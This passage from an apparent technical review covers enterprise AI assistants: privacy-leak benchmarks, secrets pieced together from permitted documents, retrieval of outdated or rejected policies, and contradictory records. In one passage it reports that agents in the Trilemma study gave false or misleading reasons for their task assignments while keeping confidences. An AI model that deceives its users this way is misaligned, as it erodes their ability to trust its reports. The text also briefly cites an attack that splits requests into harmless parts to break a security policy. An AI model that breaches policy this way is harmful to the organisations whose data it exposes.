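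*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply such norms in office work. In each of its 125 scenarios, an employee asks an assistant to send someone a message. The recipient is a superior, a subordinate, a peer, someone in a diagonal position in another part of the organisation, or an outsider, with 25 scenarios for each.

The assistant searches simulated mail, chats and notes, where it can find four essential items that the recipient needs and four sensitive items on the same subject that the recipient should not get. The researchers wrote 25 of the scenarios by hand and produced the other 100 with a language model. They then scored each message in three ways:

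- Leakage is the share of the sensitive items that the message discloses.
- Violation is the share of scenarios in which the message discloses at least one sensitive item.
- Conveyance is the share of the essential items that the message delivers.

A message with three essential items and one sensitive item therefore has 75% conveyance and 25% leakage, and it counts as a violation. These are the averages for the nine models:

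| Model | Leakage (%) | Violation (%) | Conveyance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1 | 15.8 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4 | 21.3 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8 | 21.3 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1 | 25.9 | 94.6 |
| GPT-5 | 11.2 | 27.8 | 93.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 14.6 | 31.1 | 96.2 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 32.2 | 92.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.0 | 42.6 | 87.7 |
| Grok 3 | 26.7 | 50.9 | 95.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations, but it conveyed only 53% of what recipients needed. A model that sent blank messages would have had none.

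Conveyance rose with leakage across models and directions (correlation 0.40), which Fu and colleagues interpret as a persistent trade-off between usefulness and privacy. Much of this correlation seems to come from the two DeepSeek models, which conveyed little and leaked little. Across the averages of the other seven models, the correlation is only about 0.13. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 conveyed almost the same amount, but Grok 3 committed twice as many violations.

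Who received the message mattered more. Averaged over the nine models, 40% of messages to superiors contained a violation, compared with 36% to peers, 30% to other parts of the organisation, 23% to outsiders and 21% to subordinates. The models were apparently more careful with outsiders and shared too much with superiors.

Assistants that were generally careful still made some serious mistakes. In one example, a manager asks the assistant to negotiate an office lease. The assistant's email tells the landlord both the highest rent the company hopes to pay, $52 per square foot, and the $54 at which it would walk away. Locking the sensitive documents would not have prevented this leak, because the walk-away figure also appeared in the draft term sheet, which the assistant needed for the task.

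The researchers then varied the conditions:

- Volume: as they raised the number of items of each kind from one to 12, GPT-5 committed more violations and conveyed less. The share of sensitive items it leaked fell, because there were more of them to leak. Longer items increased both conveyance and leakage.
- Model size: among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger ones conveyed more and leaked more. The researchers suggest that small models sometimes keep a secret only because they overlook it in a long document.
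- Reasoning: letting GPT-5 reason for longer reduced violations only slightly.
- User pressure: when the user asked for a thorough message, violations rose substantially. When the user listed particular sources to include, they nearly doubled, and conveyance fell.

The last result is hard to interpret because, in the example Fu and colleagues give, the user tells the assistant to mention to an employee that management has discussed a formal warning process. A manager may be wrong to ask for that, but an assistant that complies is following an instruction rather than misjudging what to leave out.

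Human reviewers mostly accepted the benchmark's norms. Three office workers checked a sample of 25 scenarios and agreed with its labels on 82.5 to 95% of items. They agreed with one another on 81 to 88.5%, so no assistant could satisfy all three on every item.

CI-Work also covers only cases where the user is entitled to see the sensitive items and the assistant might pass them to someone else. This includes the buyer who writes to a supplier, but not the buyer who asks a question and receives the restructuring memo.

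### Results on current models

Newer models have replaced all nine in that table. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 936 tasks across mail, documents, calendars and other applications. An agent based on Claude Opus 5 leaked protected information in 32.5% of tasks, one based on GPT-6 Astra in 36.9%, and one based on Gemini 3.8 Flash in 94.4%. All three completed more than 90% of ordinary tasks, so the lower leak rates don't come from refusing to work.

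These rates can't show whether models have improved since CI-Work, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The rates therefore measure performance on hard cases, not everyday use. The comparisons within the study are more informative. Agents leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time but credit-card details only 17.1%. Models have evidently learned to recognise information that is sensitive almost everywhere, but they do much worse when the setting determines whether information should be shared. The software around the model also matters, since Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in a different agent program.

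An earlier stress test, *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), gives more reason to doubt that an agent must leak information to be useful. It compared 15 agents on 117 everyday requests. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81% of cases and leaked in 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 97% and leaked in 98%.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested still newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The test runs on a simulated company that the researchers' employer, Eon, sells as a product. The 19 models sent sensitive data to the wrong audience in 249 of 2,304 completed runs, or 11%. Many of the tasks tested for other kinds of misconduct, so the rate was probably higher in the tasks that tested for disclosure.

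### Secrets pieced together from permitted facts

Suppose Hallam finds the memo and restricts access to it. Three other documents remain open to all staff, each for a good reason. According to a purchasing forecast, an outside firm will paint the pumps from April. The staff directory lists nine people in the paint shop. The room calendar shows that the personnel director will hold nine individual meetings there in February. If a painter asks what is changing in the paint shop next year, an assistant that reads all three can reply that the shop will probably close and nine people will lose their jobs.

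This is the aggregation problem. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) states it in general form. A user may read documents *d*₁ to *d*ⱼ, and a function *f* combines them into a result:

*f*(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ⱼ) = *r*

The access rule always allows the user to have *r*, because *r* depends only on documents the user can open. But the company may have good reason to withhold it.

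Database researchers ran into the same difficulty long before language models and called it the inference problem. Suppose Hallam lets staff see the average pay of each team. The nine painters earn £30,000 on average, and when a tenth joins, the average rises to £30,600. If nobody else's pay has changed, staff can work out that the newcomer earns 10 × £30,600 − 9 × £30,000 = £36,000. Banning averages for very small groups would not prevent this, because the groups here have nine and ten people.

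Intelligence agencies call this problem the mosaic effect. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) describes a 1951 case in which public sources were enough to reproduce most of a classified order of battle, the list of a military's units and how they are organised.

A database designer can work out which combinations of averages reveal a salary. Nobody can do that for a language model, because no specification describes how it combines what it reads. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* calls the problem unsolved in general. It cites an attack that split legitimate requests into parts that were each harmless but together broke the security policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 company scenarios. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025) warns that filtering out confidential documents is not enough, because a model can infer their contents from context.

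One defence is to keep a record of everything the system has delivered to each recipient and judge each new item against it. *Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) tests a system that does this and also checks where each item will go next. This system made 86 to 94% fewer unauthorised disclosures than one that judged each step separately. The comparison system also kept a history, so the gain comes from checking where items go next, and the figure doesn't show how much the history helps.

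A history would also leave out what people learn elsewhere. The painter may have heard about the February meetings over lunch. A system can only detect that three documents give away the closure if it has been told, or can infer, that the closure is a secret.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies the case where several AI agents each hold one piece of the information. It proposes that the agents either consider whether the asker has bad intentions or vote on risky questions. Looking for bad intentions would not help with the painter, who has none.

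### Fixing permissions or training judgement

Microsoft and Petri recommend starting with permissions. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* tells companies to look for confidential files open to large groups, start with the most sensitive sites, and cut access to what each job needs. This would fully solve the problem of the memo if someone finds it. The work is slow in a large company. EPC Group, a consultancy, notes that Microsoft's tools allow reviews of up to 1,000 sites a month before administrators have to write scripts. In the meantime, a company can hide whole sites from Copilot's search, although the change may take over a week to take effect on a site with more than 500,000 items.

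Policies based on sensitivity labels come closer to separating what a user may open from what the user should be told, but they can fail, as the February 2026 error showed. The bigger problem is that someone has to apply the label, and an author who overlooked a folder's permissions could easily forget the label too.

*Privacy Conductor* tested whether models could apply the labels instead, using six models and 105 invented documents from a clinic. The models chose the right level of sensitivity for 78 to 86% of documents, but the right list of roles for only 23 to 80%, depending on the model. When the researchers repeated the same request five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 resulting access decisions changed. A single expert wrote the reference labels, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, but that can't explain the changes between repeated requests. The researchers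 conclude that models can describe what a document contains but should not decide who receives it.

Others would rather improve the model's judgement. Fu and colleagues call for filtering by role and for training on privacy norms. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes training a small model this way, by rewarding proper disclosures and penalising improper ones. The model leaked less and was at least as helpful as before.

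Prompting costs less than training, but studies disagree on how well it works. Goel and Gurevych told three models to name the recipient and the relevant norms before writing. Leakage in the tasks the models attempted fell from 52 to 16%, and the share of answers containing everything required rose from 63 to 86%. When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a similar prompt, violations fell only from 28 to 22%, and conveyance dropped from 93 to 85%. GPT-5 had less room to improve, and Goel and Gurevych had selected requests that were likely to make agents leak. A company should probably expect a result closer to that of Fu and colleagues.

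The two camps disagree about whether a model can work out who ought to know something. It often could if this took only common sense. A list of planned job cuts, for example, is plainly not for everyone, whatever folder it is in. But whether the buyer has quietly joined the team planning the cuts is a fact about Hallam, and perhaps no document records it. Better models will help with the first kind of question, but someone at the company has to write down the answer to the second.

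An assistant that uses its judgement to withhold information may also mislead people. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) had AI agents assign tasks for employees, two of whom had confided that they would not work with a certain colleague because of harassment. The agents had to give reasons for their choices. Stronger instructions to keep confidences cut disclosure from 71% to 29% and then to 1%. But under the middle-strength instructions, 107 of the 135 agents that tried to avoid assignments with that colleague gave false or misleading reasons. If the painter asks Hallam's assistant outright whether the paint shop is closing, the assistant should be able to say that it can't discuss staffing plans, rather than falsely deny the closure.

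The remaining option is to ask the user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that 95.1% of participants chose "always share" for at least one kind of data, after which the agent no longer asks about that kind. Participants became more restrictive after seeing an agent make mistakes. Asking the user makes sense when the user is sending information to someone else, as when the buyer writes to the supplier. For the memo, the assistant would have to ask the author instead, because the buyer is the one who should not learn of the cuts.

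## Out-of-date records

An assistant can follow every permission and confidentiality rule and still tell Hallam's buyer "30 days" when the right answer is 45. If it cites the outdated 2023 policy, checking the link won't reveal the mistake, because the policy does contain that figure.

An answer can have any of four properties without having the others:

- Grounded: the passages that the model received support it.
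- True: it matches the facts.
- Current: it agrees with the version in force today.
- Applicable: it agrees with the version in force on the date the question is about.

| Question and answer | Grounded | True | Current | Applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period now? "30 days", from the 2023 policy | yes | no | no | no |
| Notice period now? "45 days", a guess without any passage | no | yes | yes | yes |
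| Notice period in March 2024? "30 days", from the 2023 policy | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Notice period in March 2024? "45 days", from the amendment | yes | no | yes | no |
| Painters now? "Nine", from the latest directory, though a tenth started on Monday | yes | no | yes | yes |

A program that only compared these answers with the retrieved passages would accept three wrong ones and reject a right one.

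To answer a question about a rule correctly, it is enough to find the version that applies, because an amendment that sets the notice period at 45 days makes it 45 days. Even the newest staff directory can be wrong about who works in the paint shop, because it only records who works there.

### Why search barely separates 30 days from 45

The buyer's question, "How many days' notice must we give?", contains no number, so the search has almost nothing to match against the figure in a passage. The policy and the amendment have the same subject and most of the same words, and changing one figure barely changes a passage's embedding.

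*Policy Central* (2026) describes a tool that looks for contradictions in a library of police policies. In that library, a rule that sets a minimum of 20 hours and another that sets a minimum of 16 are each other's nearest neighbours. *NumColBERT* (2026) likewise notes that embedding-based search has limited ability to compare numbers.

Similarity scores also cannot show that an amendment replaces a policy rather than the reverse, because the cosine similarity of the two is the same in either order. *GVD* (2026) argues more generally that text-matching scores cannot express contradiction or one-way relations.

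A single near-copy of the right document can make search much less accurate. In a test of code search, *ExecRetrieval* (2026) found that the best system's score for its top result fell from 0.993 to 0.678 when the collection contained one near-copy of the right program. The test covered code rather than policy, but Hallam's archive has the same problem.

*LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) tested search on 80 invented company policies, each with a current and a superseded version, using three wordings of a question for each policy (240 questions in all). When the ranking took account of each document's status and year, the search put the right document first for 89.6% of questions. Without that step, the figure was 48.3%, about what choosing between the two versions at random would give. The search matched words rather than embeddings, so the problem isn't limited to embedding-based search. When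 Shams corrupted the documents' metadata, the figure was 55.4% even with that step.

Shams also tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a set of faults. When the system supplied text from the wrong session, 77.6% of the answers were grounded but wrong. In one case the assistant said 30 days when the right answer was 45. The 77.6% figure doesn't measure how often old policies mislead a model. When the fault was a stale index, only 0.7% of answers were grounded but wrong, although none of the runs succeeded. In the example Shams prints, the assistant gave no usable answer.

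Shams worked alone and used synthetic policies with status labels that many real files lack. Still, the result is a good reason for a company not to rely on a grounding check alone.

### Four problems that need different remedies

An assistant that gives the wrong notice period may have met any of four problems:

- A stale index: the amendment hasn't reached the index yet, so no ranking method can help.
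- A superseded document: the index holds both the policy and the amendment, and the search prefers the policy. Better ranking or filtering can fix this.
- A rejected draft: the newest document proposes 60 days but was never in force. The software needs to know its status as well as its date.
- A reverted change: the directors vote to return to 30 days. The oldest figure is now right again, and software that has retired it for good will be wrong.

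A reverted change is especially hard to detect because it can look the same as a new copy of an old file. Suppose the figure was 30 days in the 2023 policy and 45 in its replacement, and someone then copies the 2023 policy into a new project folder. The index records 30, then 45, then 30, just as it would if the directors had restored the old rule. Software that uses only the subject, the figures and their order must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

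In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) proves this and measures the effect on 130 changes taken from software fixes. A memory system that replaced old values with new ones answered 98.5% of questions correctly. When Yadav fed it all the old statements again, accuracy fell to 10.8%. Adding a guard that blocked retired values from being reactivated raised accuracy to 97.7%. Yadav designed the guard after seeing the failure and tested it on the same cases, so its accuracy would probably be lower on new ones.

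The guard would also ignore a genuine decision to go back to 30 days. A better model wouldn't solve this, because the information it needs is missing. Hallam could supply that information by recording the directors' decisions, and restore an old rule only when the record shows they decided to.

### What an old document does to a good answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested whether a capable model recognises an out-of-date document by itself. They used 317 cases in which the right answer had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. They first asked each question without any document and kept those the model answered correctly. Then they added one outdated document and counted how often the model's answer became wrong.

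On the medical questions, an old document with a plain, dated heading overturned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's right answers and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. With this instruction, the rates across four open models and all four subjects ranged from 17% to 91%.

Those last prompts also called the old document "most current". In a separate comparison on the medical questions, that label made no detectable difference once the instruction was there, though including it seems to make the test unfair. The instruction is realistic, since builders of company assistants want the model to answer from the retrieved passages and not from memory.

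The problem also affected a stronger model, GPT-5.5. It answered 92 to 100% of the questions correctly on its own, but one old document overturned 74 of its 83 right answers in medicine (89%). In the other subjects, where the samples were small, the rate was 11 to 26%. Newer models may do better.

These rates don't apply directly to a company's archive, because the test counts only questions that the model can answer from its training, and no public model has been trained on Hallam's notice period. The company is probably worse off, since training on current medical advice gives a model some basis for rejecting an old leaflet but none for rejecting Hallam's 2023 policy. The models' tendency to follow documents does carry over. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the up-to-date medical document instead, the models corrected 97 to 100% of the answers they had got wrong on their own.

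A second experiment is more useful to a company. For 50 of the changes, the researchers asked each model to choose between the old answer and the new one. They asked twice with the same old evidence, changing only the date of the question, so that the evidence was valid the first time and superseded the second. When the prompt gave only dates, the two largest open models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, switched answers in only six or seven of the 50 cases. When the prompt stated when the old evidence stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50. Llama switched in 47 when the limit was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Models with seven or eight billion parameters improved much less.

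A line on the 2023 policy such as "applied until June 2025" may therefore help far more than the date on its cover. But the test offered the new answer as one of two choices, whereas Hallam's assistant would still have to retrieve the amendment to find the new figure, 45.

Asking the model whether a document is out of date is less dependable. Llama 3.1 8B correctly labelled all 87 old medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Even when it recognised an old document, it answered wrongly in 35 of 53 cases.

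### Weighting by age

The simplest remedy lowers a document's score as it gets older. One version multiplies similarity by a factor that shrinks with age:

score = similarity × *e*^(−0.1 × age in years)

Suppose the buyer asks in December 2026. Hallam's rejected draft dates from early 2026, but someone moved it to another folder the month before, and the file store gave it a new date.

| Document | Similarity | Recorded age | Score |
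|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 policy (30 days) | 0.84 | 3.5 years | 0.59 |
| Amendment in force (45 days) | 0.82 | 18 months | 0.71 |
| Rejected draft (60 days) | 0.80 | 1 month | 0.79 |

The formula keeps the old policy from ranking first, as it would have on similarity alone, but ranks the draft first instead. Correcting the draft's date would not help, because the draft would still score 0.74 at its true age of about ten months.

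Adjusting the rate of 0.1 would not help much either, because nobody could find the narrow range that works without already knowing the answer. The amendment ranks above the policy only if the rate is above about 0.012, and it ranks above the draft only if the rate is below about 0.017.

Another formula adds the two parts instead of multiplying them. In *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025), the score is

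α cos(*q*, *d*) + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age in days / *h*)

where *h* is the half-life, the time in which a document loses half its freshness. The defaults are α = 0.7 and *h* = 14 days. With these settings the draft scores 0.63, the 2023 policy 0.59 and the amendment 0.57, so the document in force comes last. A half-life of two weeks leaves the policy and the amendment with no freshness at all, and similarity decides between them.

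How quickly a system should discount older records depends on the kind of information. *Chronofy* (2026) found that the best value of its decay setting ranged from 0 for stable medical diagnoses to 10 for political events, and that simply preferring the newest item did harm. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives an example where discounting by age works well: a patient's old and new cancer treatments match the question "What is Patient A's current status?" equally closely, and a freshness factor ranks the new one first. Treatments change often enough for age to be informative, but a notice rule stays in force until someone replaces it, so a ten-year-old rule can be as binding as one from last week.

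Ahmed and colleagues tested a method that ranked documents by similarity, date and a small bonus for wording about replacement. Each search covered one current and two outdated documents. With correct dates, the method cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. Without dates, it made little difference. With wrong dates, it never selected the current document, which is a risk for any company whose file store changes a document's date when someone moves it.

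### Recording when a rule applies

A validity interval records when a rule starts and stops applying. The 2023 policy's interval runs from June 2023 to June 2025, and the amendment's runs from June 2025 with no end date. The rejected draft has no interval. Today falls only within the amendment's interval.

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, use such intervals to rank documents. If a question is about time *t* and a clause applies from *s* to *e*, the distance between them is

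Δ = 0 if *s* ≤ *t* ≤ *e*, and otherwise the smaller of |*t* − *s*| and |*t* − *e*|

Their system combines this distance with the dates when the question and the document entered the system to produce a score that falls as the distance grows. It then mixes that score with similarity, giving time more weight when the question mentions a date.

They tested it on 12,000 synthetic questions in Korean about law, university rules, company policy and terms of service. The measure, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right documents rank near the top. Plain keyword search scored 0.209 and the version with intervals scored 0.282. Removing every document whose dates didn't fit scored only 0.168, worse than plain keyword search. One likely reason is that a missing or misread date eliminates the right document, whereas a penalty only lowers its rank. Even a filter with perfect date information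 scored just 0.332, so much of the difficulty came from something other than dates.

Few company documents state their interval, so software has to infer it. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *NuggetIndex*, describe how:

1. A language model splits each document into single facts.
2. The software takes a fact's start date from the text, or uses the document's date if the text gives none. The end stays open unless the text states one.
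3. If a later revision of the document omits the fact, the software closes the interval at that revision.
4. If a newer fact gives a different value for the same thing and at least two independent sources support it, the older fact ends where the newer one begins.

Each fact then has a status of active, deprecated or contested, and the search leaves out deprecated facts. In tests on public text, this raised the share of answers that were correct for their date by nine percentage points.

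The two-source rule protects the index from a single mistaken document, but it suits a company badly, because one signed amendment should outweigh any number of emails. At Hallam, only the amendment sets the notice at 45 days, so it could not replace the 2023 figure. If two people had summarised the draft in their emails, the draft's 60 days would have enough sources to replace the 45.

The draft could also mislead software that uses a document's text to work out the period when a rule applies. If the draft contains the words "from 1 March 2026, the notice period is 60 days", it appears to be in force today. The software has to store whether anyone approved the document, as well as the dates it mentions.

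The search program must also act on these marks. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five systems that store memories for AI agents. In each of nine scenarios, they loaded every system with a revoked policy, such as a rule that let one reviewer approve a software release, and its replacement. Two systems, Graphiti and mem0, returned both records and ranked the revoked one higher in every scenario. Agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Graphiti did this by default, but mem0 did so only after the researchers changed a retrieval setting.

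The agents received the text of the records but not the revocation marks, so they couldn't tell which policy was void. The researchers address this with a guard that checks each record as the agent reads it and withholds the revoked ones. The guard works only when the revocation mark is visible or the two records clearly conflict.

### Linking a document to its replacement

A version graph stores each document's history so that the search doesn't have to infer it. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) describes a design in which a language model reads the title and version from a file's first pages. The software then groups the versions of each document, puts them in order and labels every passage with its version. It also records what changed between successive versions, either from a published list of changes or by comparing the files. When a user asks a question, a model classifies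 it as a request for content, a list of versions or a change, and the software searches the matching part of the graph.

This system correctly answered 90% of 100 questions about 34 files of software documentation, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval and 64% for GraphRAG, which builds a network of the things that documents mention. It correctly answered all 20 questions about the content of a particular version, while ordinary retrieval answered 55% of them correctly. The gain was smaller with Llama 3 8B, a small model, with which this system scored 55% and ordinary retrieval scored 47%.

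Software documentation suits this method because its versions are numbered, but Hallam's policy, amendment and draft may have unrelated titles. If the software did group them, it would probably treat the draft as the latest version.

Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, starts from the relation of replacement instead of the order of versions. Write *d* → *d*′ when *d*′ supersedes *d*, directly or through a chain of replacements, and let *A* be the documents that an ordinary search finds. The system should

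1. add everything that supersedes a document in *A*: cl(*A*) = *A* ∪ {*d*′ : *d* → *d*′ for some *d* in *A*}
2. keep only the documents that nothing in the enlarged set supersedes: front(cl(*A*))

If the search finds only the 2023 policy, the first step adds the amendment and the second removes the policy. Choosing the newest document on the same subject would instead return the rejected draft. Bacellar shows that any method that uses only subjects and dates can fail in this way. A document's rank can also matter more than its date, as when a statute prevails over a later court decision.

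The links don't automatically exclude the draft. If the search finds it, the second step keeps it because nothing has replaced it. Hallam would have to record the directors' rejection as a document that supersedes the draft, or keep unapproved drafts out of the search.

Bacellar tested the approach on three collections of real records. The table shows how often the controlling document was among the first five results.

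| Records | Embedding search | Search plus links |
|---|---|---|
| 159 security flaws and their fixes | 27.0% | 97.5% |
| 122 US Supreme Court decisions and the rulings that overturned them | 17.2% | 92.6% |
| 500 drug approvals and later recalls | 6.4% | 77.4% |

Embedding search did badly because the newer document often uses different words from the question. For example, people ask whether a flaw is "still unpatched", but the fix appears in a note about a new release. Keyword search found 89.3% of the court rulings because a court names the case it overrules. The links did only slightly better there, and the difference could be chance. In the security test, GPT-4o mini wrongly said that no fix existed on 39% of questions when it used embedding search, and on 16% when it used the links.

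These results show how well a system can follow links it already has. The security records, for instance, share identifiers that connect a flaw to its fix. A company would usually have to create such links first.

Out-of-date records are easiest to catch when an amendment says what it replaces. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (Chakraborty and Guha, 2026) gives the example of an invented building contract from 2020 that requires Grade 25 concrete. A 2022 amendment deletes that clause and requires Grade 30, and a 2024 addendum then requires Grade 40 for the station box. A search that finds the 2020 clause can follow two "supersedes" links to the current grade for the station box. The links have to connect clauses rather than whole documents, because the addendum still allows Grade 30 for some retaining walls.

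On 20 questions about US federal regulations, their system gave 19 correct and complete answers, while ordinary retrieval gave five. The test is small, and its accuracy measure counts the words an answer shares with its source, so it would barely distinguish "Grade 30" from "Grade 40".

If Hallam's amendment begins "This replaces section 4 of the 2023 purchasing policy", a language model can link it to that section. If the amendment only states the new figure, someone in purchasing has to add the link. These links can't settle disagreements between documents when neither replaces the other.

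### When a user wants the old version

Deleting superseded documents would prevent many of these errors, but some questions can't be answered without the old versions. If an auditor asks whether Hallam gave a supplier enough notice in March 2024, the right rule is the 30 days that applied then. An old rule can also remain in force for some people. One category of question in Nam and colleagues' test covers these exceptions, such as students who enrolled before 2021 and still follow the old graduation rules. If Hallam's amendment had exempted existing contracts, the buyer would still need the 2023 policy today.

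Current assistants often answer incorrectly when asked how things stood at an earlier time. In *MMEnterprise-Bench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a workplace with 7,140 messages, reports, slides and other records, and kept the old versions when someone made a correction. They asked ten models 212 questions about earlier states, such as what a deadline was as of 14:00. With ten retrieved records, the models answered between 13% and 34% of the questions correctly. With 50 records, the best model answered 56% correctly.

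*Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* proposes removing every document written after the date in question. This can help, but a document's date may differ from the date its rule takes effect. Suppose the directors signed the amendment on 10 June 2025 and it took effect on 20 June. An auditor who asks what notice Hallam owed on 15 June needs the effective date, and the answer is 30 days because the amendment was not yet in force. An auditor who asks whether the buyer could have known about the change by 15 June needs the date the amendment reached the archive.

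Showing the model both versions every time can make it less accurate. In another of Yadav's experiments, accuracy on questions about the present was 95.4% when the model saw only the current value and 84.6% when it also saw the old one. It seems better to search current rules by default and include older ones when the question mentions a past date or an exception. The assistant can also say when a rule took effect. If it tells the auditor "45 days, since June 2025", the auditor can see that the answer doesn't cover March 2024.

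## Records that contradict each other

Suppose the buyer asks what Hallam's revenue was in the third quarter. The sales team's report gives £4.2 million and the finance team's gives £3.9 million. Both reports are current, both teams stand by their figures, and the assistant can cite a document for either one.

### What counts as a conflict

Whether the two reports contradict each other depends on what each team counted. If both added up the value of pumps delivered in the quarter, at least one figure is wrong. If sales counted orders signed and finance counted deliveries, both figures may be right, and the buyer's question is ambiguous because "revenue" could mean either.

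In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tell these cases apart by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers at once. They sorted 458 web searches by why the results disagreed and described how a good answer should handle each kind of disagreement. Most of their scheme applies to a company's documents, but a company also has to deal with documents that contradict what the model learned in training.

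| Situation | Example at Hallam | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Sales and finance both report the value of deliveries, but their totals differ | Choose by a rule, report both or refer the question |
| Supersession | The 2023 policy sets 30 days' notice and its amendment sets 45 | Give the rule in force |
| Ambiguous question | Sales counts orders and finance counts deliveries | Give both figures and what each measures |
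| Difference of opinion | Two engineers disagree on whether a new foundry's castings are good enough | Report both views |
| Conflict with training | Hallam's financial year starts in April, but the model learned that a third quarter usually runs from July to September | Follow Hallam's calendar |

A company's documents can contradict what the model learned in training, and comparing the documents with one another won't reveal this. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for such conflicts by asking the model the same question with and without the documents. If the answers differ, the system follows the documents. The check was right in 81 of 100 test cases.

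It is unclear how often company searches turn up conflicts. A study cited in *ConflictScore* found contradictory evidence on the public web for 25% of unambiguous questions. Conflicts seem rarer in the company logs that *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used at China Mobile. Only 27 of the 309 conflicts in the test occurred naturally, and the researchers had to create the rest.

### What models do with a conflict

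Models often give one side and leave out the other. Miao and colleagues gave 13 models questions with contradictory passages and counted how often each model recognised the contradiction in its answer. The rates ran from 18.5% for GPT-4.1 to 44.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Some prompts included a rule for handling conflicts, such as citing both sources when audit and management reports disagree. All 13 models recognised more conflicts with such a rule. Miao and colleagues did not assign the rules at random, so the questions that came with them may have been easier. Still, a company can add a rule to its own prompt with little effort.

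Newer models also struggle. In Lee and colleagues' simulated workplace, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 36% of 212 questions about contradictory sources when given ten retrieved records, and 55% when given 50. The search caused some of these errors, because across the whole test the ten records contained only 41% of the evidence needed.

A model can mix up related corrections. In one example, a team revised a memo to correct a count of interviews from 43 to 34 and add a new row with the value 23. A separate notes page still showed 32. When asked for the value in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the corrected interview count, 34, instead of 23.

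When a model has to choose between contradictory records, the name of the source affects its choice. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables about invented people, places and products. They first recorded how likely each model was to choose each answer when neither table had a source. Then they attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probabilities changed.

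The models generally ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Of the 13 models, 11 ranked both agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. The models also gave more weight to newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers.

Repetition reversed this ranking. When the table from a social media user appeared twice and the government's table once, all 13 models favoured the user's answer. The second copy moved the probabilities by 30 percentage points on average, although it came from the same user and added no evidence. Identical tables from two different users moved them by 34 points. When the researchers merged those two into one table that named both users, the shift was only six points, and the models still favoured the government's answer. The models apparently responded to repeated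 text rather than to the number of people who agreed.

Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect of repetition but usually did not restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. In one small model, training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect by 79% and kept 73% of the original preference for government sources. All 13 models are fairly small by current standards and had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so a frontier model that reasons may resist repetition better.

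In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 samples covering six kinds of conflict. On the three kinds with a single right answer, the best model scored 68% when the evidence came from different times, 62% when some of it was false, and 44% when the conflict lay in the reasoning.

The other three kinds called for a balanced summary. For these, the researchers estimated each document's contribution by measuring how much less likely the model's answer became without it, averaged over different combinations of the other documents. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of ambiguous questions, the first document contributed 69%, compared with an equal share of about a third, since each question had about three documents. All seven models gave the first document more than an equal share. Shuffling the documents did not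 fix this, presumably because one of them still has to come first.

Failure to detect the conflicts does not fully explain the models' errors. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and the classifier could distinguish contradictory inputs from consistent ones for most kinds of conflict. By adjusting those activations so that the first document had less influence, they raised the model's accuracy on temporal conflicts from 20% to 39%. A company can do this only if it has the model's weights.

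A search usually puts the closest match first, so this bias could decide which figure Hallam's buyer gets. If the sales report uses the buyer's word "revenue" and the finance report uses "turnover", the assistant may give the sales figure for that reason alone.

### How copies can look like agreement

Suppose the £4.2 million is a typing error on one page of the sales report, and colleagues have copied that page into five project folders. A search could return all five copies and one finance report. The copies would look like five separate sources that contradict the finance report, both in the model's input and to a reader who glances at the citations.

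Schuster and colleagues used invented tables rather than internal documents, and they repeated a table only once, so the risk to a company is inferred. But their result is still a concern because company archives accumulate near-duplicates, which tend to fill the top search results.

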